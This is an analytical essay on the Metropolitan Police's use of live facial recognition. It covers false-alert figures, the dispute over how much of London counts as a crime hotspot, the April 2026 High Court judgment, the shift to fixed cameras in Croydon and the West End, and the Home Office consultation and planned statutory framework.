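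The Met had also raised the threshold, from 0.6 at the time of the stop to 0.64 in July 2024. From January to early September 2024, there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces. In the rest of 2024, none of the 453 alerts was false. There were 12 false alerts from January to early October 2025. A higher threshold might not have helped Thompson, since the system found a strong likeness between the brothers.

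The new policy allows LFR in three cases: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect public events and critical infrastructure, and to find someone whom specific intelligence places at a location. The claimants concentrated on crime hotspots. The policy defines these as areas about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Police can also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot.

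Chiswick explained in a witness statement that the Met finds hotspots by dividing London into fixed hexagons with sides of 200 metres. It scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they did and the number of days on which they happened. The score also takes account of neighbouring hexagons, so crimes just over a boundary still count.

Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, calculated for the claimants that 47% of London could count as a crime hotspot. Another 38% was close enough to a hotspot for the police to use cameras there, making 85% in all. Hotspots can cover almost half of London because an area can qualify if either its crime rate or the rise in that rate is in the top quarter. If the two were unrelated, about 44% of areas would qualify (1 − 0.75 × 0.75).

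Chiswick objected that Utley had included back gardens, business premises and the River Thames, and had treated all the land around a hotspot as an access route. In the Met's own model, hotspots covered 25% of London, and the parts of them where the police could deploy covered 7.6%. Utley then repeated his analysis for roads and paths alone and got 62%, made up of 52% in hotspots and 10% on access routes.

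The 7.6% is a share of all London's land and the 62% is a share of its roads and paths, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. Chiswick and Utley still disagree about whether hotspots cover a quarter of the city or half. Chiswick's figure reflects how the Met scores its hexagons, while Utley's comes from the published definition, which is the better guide to what the rules allow.

Holgate and Farbey thought that neither of Utley's totals helped them, because how much of London a policy covers doesn't determine whether it is clear or arbitrary. They refused to admit his reports or Chiswick's last statement in reply, comparing the exchange to a game of ping pong.

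Her evidence on crowds impressed them more. The claimants said that the police could choose almost any busy place in London and wait for someone on the list to walk past. Chiswick replied that the Met chooses places because of their crime rather than how busy they are. The cameras detected 97 faces a minute at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush but fewer than nine in Thornton Heath, and both were hotspots. Tate Modern and Tower Bridge are busy but would not qualify.

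The Equality and Human Rights Commission intervened in writing. Its statistician counted 1,707,194 faces scanned in 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. The Commission accepted that the police could use LFR responsibly. But it urged the judges to reconsider how intrusive LFR was, citing the scale of the scanning, advances in AI and the risk of deterring protest. The judges saw no significant change in the technology since *Bridges* and would not rule on future uses.

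### Why the Met won

Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The claimants mainly complained that the policy left officers too free to choose where to use LFR, partly because it let them rely on "operational experience" to identify a hotspot. The judges replied that this phrase meant the Met's accumulated knowledge of crime in London, not one officer's hunch, and that officers had to apply that knowledge to a specific test. They also found that the rules on purpose, people and place worked together. An officer cannot get approval just because a street is busy, but must show that the deployment fits one of the permitted purposes and has a watchlist that matches that purpose.

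The Met's barrister conceded that some categories on a hotspot list have no link to the location. The judges did not think this mattered much. They reasoned that if a list can find some people, adding others does not increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by. But figures in their own judgment cast doubt on this. The National Physical Laboratory's false alert rate was one in 6,000 faces for a list of 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 for a list of 1,000. Longer lists therefore put more innocent people at risk of a stop, although the risk is small at the Met's current threshold.

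The claimants also pointed out that the Met seemed to have used the same watchlist in different places. The judges agreed that coincidence did not easily explain why the lists were identical in size. But they said this concerned how the Met applied its policy, not whether the policy was clear enough, and the claimants had not prepared a case on it.

Nobody argued proportionality, so the court did not decide whether the Met's use of LFR is justified by its results. The policy requires the authorising officer to ask whether LFR would achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the benefits outweigh the interference with people's rights. The judges counted this requirement as a safeguard against arbitrary decisions, but they did not decide whether officers had answered the questions correctly at any deployment. The claimants did not raise the equality duty either,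 and the judges said their barrister "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination.

The judgment confirms that the Metropolitan Police's policy is clear enough to count as law. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, claimed more than this in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, where he said that the judgment "confirms that the Met is right". In June 2026, Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* reported that the claimants planned to appeal.

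### From vans to lampposts

In May 2023 Chiswick reassured MPs that LFR was a "closed loop" between a van and the cameras on it, with no link to other cameras in London. In December she told the Lords that existing CCTV cameras would not work for LFR, because they were too high to catch faces well and an officer had to be nearby to respond. Travis thought moving from vehicles to fixed infrastructure would be "a big step".

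The Met began using fixed cameras in Croydon in October 2025. Over six months it used them in 24 operations, scanned more than 470,000 people and made 173 arrests, with one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. The force plans to have fixed cameras across Soho and the West End by the end of 2026. Computer Weekly reports that officers will monitor them remotely and can move them as crime patterns change. The cameras will operate only when officers are present, with a new watchlist each time.

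Chiswick's account of the van was accurate in 2023, and she never promised that the Met would keep to vans. The rules on watchlists and officers still apply to the new cameras, but the Met is no longer limited by having to drive equipment to each site. Remote monitoring also sends data beyond the van, and Travis had warned that networked systems would be harder to secure. The High Court's judgment offers little guidance, since Holgate and Farbey declined to consider what might follow from permanent cameras.

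LFR now leads to far more arrests per face scanned than when Yeung criticised it. In 2022 the Met made one arrest for every 18,000 faces scanned, whereas its fixed cameras in Croydon later led to one for every 2,700. Yeung's complaint about poor results is therefore much weaker, but her concern about scale still applies. The Met scanned about 61,000 people in its first four deployments of 2026, nearly half as many as in all of 2022.

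Those four deployments produced 33 alerts, none of them false, and 15 arrests. In 14 cases the police took no action, perhaps because some of the people were complying with court orders. An accurate alert can therefore lead the police to someone who has done nothing wrong that day. The policy tells the authorising officer to consider how many cameras the police will use and how much the cameras will cover, but only for the deployment being authorised.

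## Does police facial recognition need its own law?

Chiswick had practical doubts about a dedicated statute. In May 2023 she told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that regulating each technology separately was "probably not the way forward", because the technology would have changed by the time Parliament finished a law. She saw signs of this problem in the Investigatory Powers Act, which governs phone tapping and other covert surveillance. She thought a broader law would probably work better, and that the law might one day have to change to keep pace with AI as a whole.

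Her argument counts only against a narrow statute, and it applies to some rules more than others. A law that fixed the similarity threshold at 0.6 would have been out of date by July 2024, when the Met raised its threshold. But if Parliament had set rules in 2017 on who may be on a watchlist, who must approve a deployment and how long the police may keep the footage, new software would not have made them obsolete.

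### What Chiswick wanted from oversight

Chiswick was more definite about oversight. The MP Rebecca Long Bailey asked her about a data protection bill that would have abolished the biometrics commissioner's office and the code of practice on surveillance cameras. Chiswick said she was no expert on the bill, but that fewer oversight bodies would probably help, and she wanted them to ask more searching questions. She worried about "siloed oversight", because surveillance, biometrics and data had separate regulators and LFR involves all three. The bill lapsed at the 2024 general election.

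In December 2023 Chiswick told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that she wanted "a body with teeth" so that she could demonstrate how she was operating. She did not say what powers it should have. Lord McInnes asked the witnesses whether they would object to an independent body having full access to a live facial recognition programme after the event. Paul Roberts of NEC said the company was nervous about revealing its training data but would discuss it. Chiswick replied that, given NEC's position, the Met had done what it could through the National Physical Laboratory's tests. Lord Sandhurst asked whether national guidance, possibly on a statutory basis, would help. She said a national data ethics board would be very useful, but did not say whether it should be statutory.

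An exchange with Lord Filkin showed the limits of voluntary rules. The government has a transparency standard under which public bodies register the algorithms they use. Chiswick and Mark Travis of South Wales Police both said their forces met its requirements, but neither force had taken the easy step of registering, which no law required. Neither had hidden anything, and Chiswick promised to raise the matter with her national board two days later.

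Her position had changed little two years later. In December 2025, the Home Office launched a consultation on a new law with the press release *Government pledges to ramp up facial recognition and biometrics*. Speaking in it for the National Police Chiefs' Council, she said that LFR was "already subject to strong safeguards and rigorous oversight", and called the consultation a chance for the public to help shape how LFR "continues to be deployed". She neither asked for a new law nor opposed one.

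"Rigorous" was an overstatement. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner was one of the checks on the Met that she had named to MPs, but the biometrics half of the job had been vacant for almost a year before William Webster took it up that November, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

### The case for a statute, and for going slowly

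Chiswick's evidence did not persuade the Lords committee. In January 2024 it wrote to the Home Secretary that LFR might be valuable to the police but lacked a clear legal foundation, and that Parliament should authorise a framework for it. Computer Weekly lists two former biometrics commissioners, Paul Wiles and Fraser Sampson, and an independent legal review by the barrister Matthew Ryder among those who had already called for regulation. The Home Office usually answered that a "comprehensive" framework already existed.

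Karen Yeung gave the peers two reasons for legislating. The practical reason was that a statute could make human rights law easier for officers to apply. The constitutional reason was that technology that can identify people across a whole country needs safeguards for democratic freedoms, which she wanted a specific legislative regime to provide. Big Brother Watch adds in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that this intrusive technology has spread through police forces and private companies without any specific legislation. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has concentrated on whether the existing rules are clear enough to keep police use necessary and proportionate.

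The High Court's ruling for the Met in April 2026 makes it harder to argue that the present arrangements are unlawful, but it does not weaken these reasons much. The judges approved the Met's policy, which the Met can rewrite, and other forces have their own policies. When Baroness Chakrabarti complained in 2023 of "totally differential criteria" around the country, only two forces had their own systems. Many more use LFR now.

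Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, has made the best-known academic case for building on existing law. In a 2023 article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, he argued that calls to ban or severely restrict LFR rested on exaggerated risks, and that Britain should regulate it incrementally. This approach lets regulators and courts respond to problems that have actually occurred, but they respond slowly, and often only if someone sues. Edward Bridges complained about a deployment in December 2017, and the Court of Appeal did not rule that South Wales Police's rules were too loose until August 2020.

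Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposes an Act of Parliament for the general rules, the main safeguards and oversight, with secondary legislation for the details. Ministers make secondary legislation under powers that an Act gives them, and can usually change it much faster than the Act itself. This largely answers Chiswick's worry about laws going out of date. However, Parliament examines secondary legislation less closely and can rarely amend it, so the choice of which rules go into the Act is very important.

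### The European rule

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act on the Friday before the Lords hearing. Chakrabarti told Chiswick that the Act would ban the police from using live biometric identification in most circumstances without a judge's approval. She expected it to influence the European Court of Human Rights eventually. Yeung said that Britain was becoming "an outlier as a democratic state" in how fast it was adopting the technology. Chiswick answered Chakrabarti's question about the legal basis in Britain but did not discuss the comparison with other countries.

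The AI Act does not bind the UK. Its rule on live identification took effect in February 2025 and bans police from using it in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to counter a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even then, a member state must first pass a law allowing such use.

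The police also need prior authorisation for each use, from a court or from an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete the data. In the Met, one of the force's own superintendents gives the approval.

The limits on purpose would probably change the Met's practice more than the need for a judge's approval would. The EU rule allows the police to use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual, whereas the Met fills its watchlists by category and has used lists of more than 16,800 people. Of the people arrested in Croydon on 7 December 2023, the rape suspect could have been a lawful target in an EU country that had opted in, but the person who had missed a court date over a road traffic offence and those wanted only for criminal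 damage or fraud could not. Since people wanted by the courts account for more than half of the Met's LFR arrests, the police would lose many of the results they cite in favour of LFR if Britain adopted a version of this rule. Critics might reply that such an intrusive method was never justified for these cases.

### The consultation

According to Computer Weekly, Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, told the Lords committee in July 2025 that she was working on a governance framework, but did not say whether it would be statutory. The Home Office settled that question with its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), which ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026.

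Like Chiswick, ministers said that the police already had a legal basis for using LFR, in common law and a "patchwork" of other laws, the word she had used in both hearings. But they concluded that this legal basis did not give the police enough confidence to use the technology "at significantly greater scale", or give the public enough confidence that the police would use it responsibly. Someone in Croydon who wanted to understand the rules for the cameras on the high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation and a national guidance document, as well as the Met's own policy, legal documents and impact assessments.

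The government therefore wanted a law partly so that the police could use facial recognition more, while most of the critics wanted one to restrain the police. Clear rules can do some of both, but the two aims lead to different statutes. A law designed mainly to expand use could give existing practice a firmer legal basis and leave the watchlists much as they are.

The Home Office proposed that the law cover live, retrospective and officer-initiated facial recognition, and asked how much further it should go. It might also cover other biometrics, such as recognising people by their voice or walk, and software that searches CCTV for a particular jacket or car. Another possibility was "inferential" technology, which guesses at emotions or intentions from people's movements. One example was a system that alerts the police when someone paces repeatedly at a known suicide spot.

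The Home Office proposed common principles for all these tools, rather than separate rules for each. Whether an interference with privacy is justified would depend on factors such as the seriousness of the harm and whether the police collect the data openly or secretly. This approach is close to the broad law that Chiswick had preferred. The Home Office also asked whether some uses should need more senior or independent approval, and when the police should be able to search other government databases. The last question matters a great deal because the government keeps passport photographs for 80 years.

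It also proposed a single oversight body to set standards, investigate misuse and enforce the rules. The Home Office's *Options assessment* lists seven existing bodies or types of body with an oversight role, including the Forensic Science Regulator and police and crime commissioners, and the consultation adds the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Independent Office for Police Conduct. Chiswick had complained of overlap among four or five bodies.

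### How people responded

The Home Office received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), but did not treat them as representative of public opinion. To gauge public opinion, it used a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, in which 88% thought it at least sometimes acceptable for the police to use LFR to locate suspects. That 88% could range from people who would accept the cameras only in a search for a terrorist to people who would put them on every high street.

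The organisations that responded disagreed more about what the law should contain than about whether to legislate. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* recommends a model inspired by the EU's, with a short list of legitimate purposes in the legislation itself and independent authorisation. The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) wanted a technology-neutral law that covered every public body engaged in law enforcement, including local councils and the tax and benefits departments, so that no tool or agency could escape it. Chiswick also favoured a broad law, but her reason was that it would not become outdated.

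In *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO welcomed the aim of greater clarity but insisted that data protection law must remain central. This complicates the plan for a single overseer, because the police would still answer to the Information Commissioner for their handling of biometric data. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026) called the consultation a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" and wanted a regulator that would turn principles such as necessity into working rules.

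Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that in June, while the government was considering its answer, digital rights groups wrote jointly to the Home Office listing the minimum human rights protections they thought the law needed.

### What the government decided

The Home Office had promised a response within 12 weeks but took nearly 38. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, it said the government intended to introduce a statutory framework for the police and other public bodies, with "specific powers and obligations" for those authorised to use the technology. This would provide the express power that Chakrabarti could not find in 2023.

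The power in the bill may not differ much from the one the police already rely on. Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reports that Cooper's successor, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs in July that the bill would codify the case law, the common law powers and the duties under data protection law. Codifying a power makes it easier to find and harder to challenge, but doesn't necessarily narrow it.

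The main new duty is that police use must be "intelligence led and proportionate". The Home Office's accompanying press release, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), explains this as using LFR only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". That is slightly looser than the "some likelihood" Chiswick described to MPs. In a city the size of London, wanted people could be present almost anywhere. Unless the bill is stricter than the press release, this duty would add little to the Met's current policy.

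The law will also require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The Met and South Wales Police have already done this with the National Physical Laboratory, but a statutory duty would also apply to less careful forces.

The government and the new regulator will also draw up a statutory code of practice that every force must follow. This is the biggest change from the system Chiswick defended, in which the College of Policing writes the national guidance and each force writes its own policy, because the police would no longer have the final say over their own rules. It is still unclear how strict the code will be. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she would not expect the police to use the technology over an unpaid parking fine. The harder cases are shoplifters and people who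 have missed a court date.

The press release does not say who will authorise deployments. Liberty had asked for independent authorisation and the consultation had raised the possibility, but nothing in the press release suggests that a superintendent's approval will no longer be enough.

Chiswick did better on oversight. A new independent body will take over and expand the work of existing overseers, monitor whether forces comply and advise ministers on new technologies. In extreme cases it will be able to ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Chiswick never asked for a regulator that could get the Met's cameras switched off, but that is a natural reading of what she told the Lords.

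The plan goes beyond what she requested in two other ways. It covers some safeguarding work as well as law enforcement, and it includes a promise of a separate code for shops and other businesses that use facial recognition against crime. In 2023 she mentioned private use, including that football clubs might one day run their own systems, but did not call for rules on it.

Al Murray, director of PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing, spoke for the police in the November announcement and welcomed the commitment to "a clearer framework". Senior police figures have therefore accepted the government's plan, but neither Chiswick's statements nor Murray's amount to a campaign for a statute.

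### What the bill still has to settle

Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, replied on 17 November in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He supported the general direction but was worried about the detail. He had watched recent live facial recognition deployments and seen differences in practice between forces, which he thought national standards could reduce. He was pleased that the new body would have compliance powers and that Parliament could add technologies to the framework later.

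But he wanted to know which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code. He also asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. These questions cover most of what the critics and the police disagree about. If the Act requires only that use be proportionate and leaves the rest to the code, ministers will be able to loosen the watchlist rules without another Act.

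The government plans to include the framework in its Police Reform Bill, which had not reached Parliament when Webster wrote. But it has already put £11 million into tripling the number of LFR vans available to forces in England and Wales. On 25 November the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into policing technology, including LFR. In *New inquiry* (2026), the committee asks whether new tools are delivering the expected benefits and notes concerns about bias in facial recognition.
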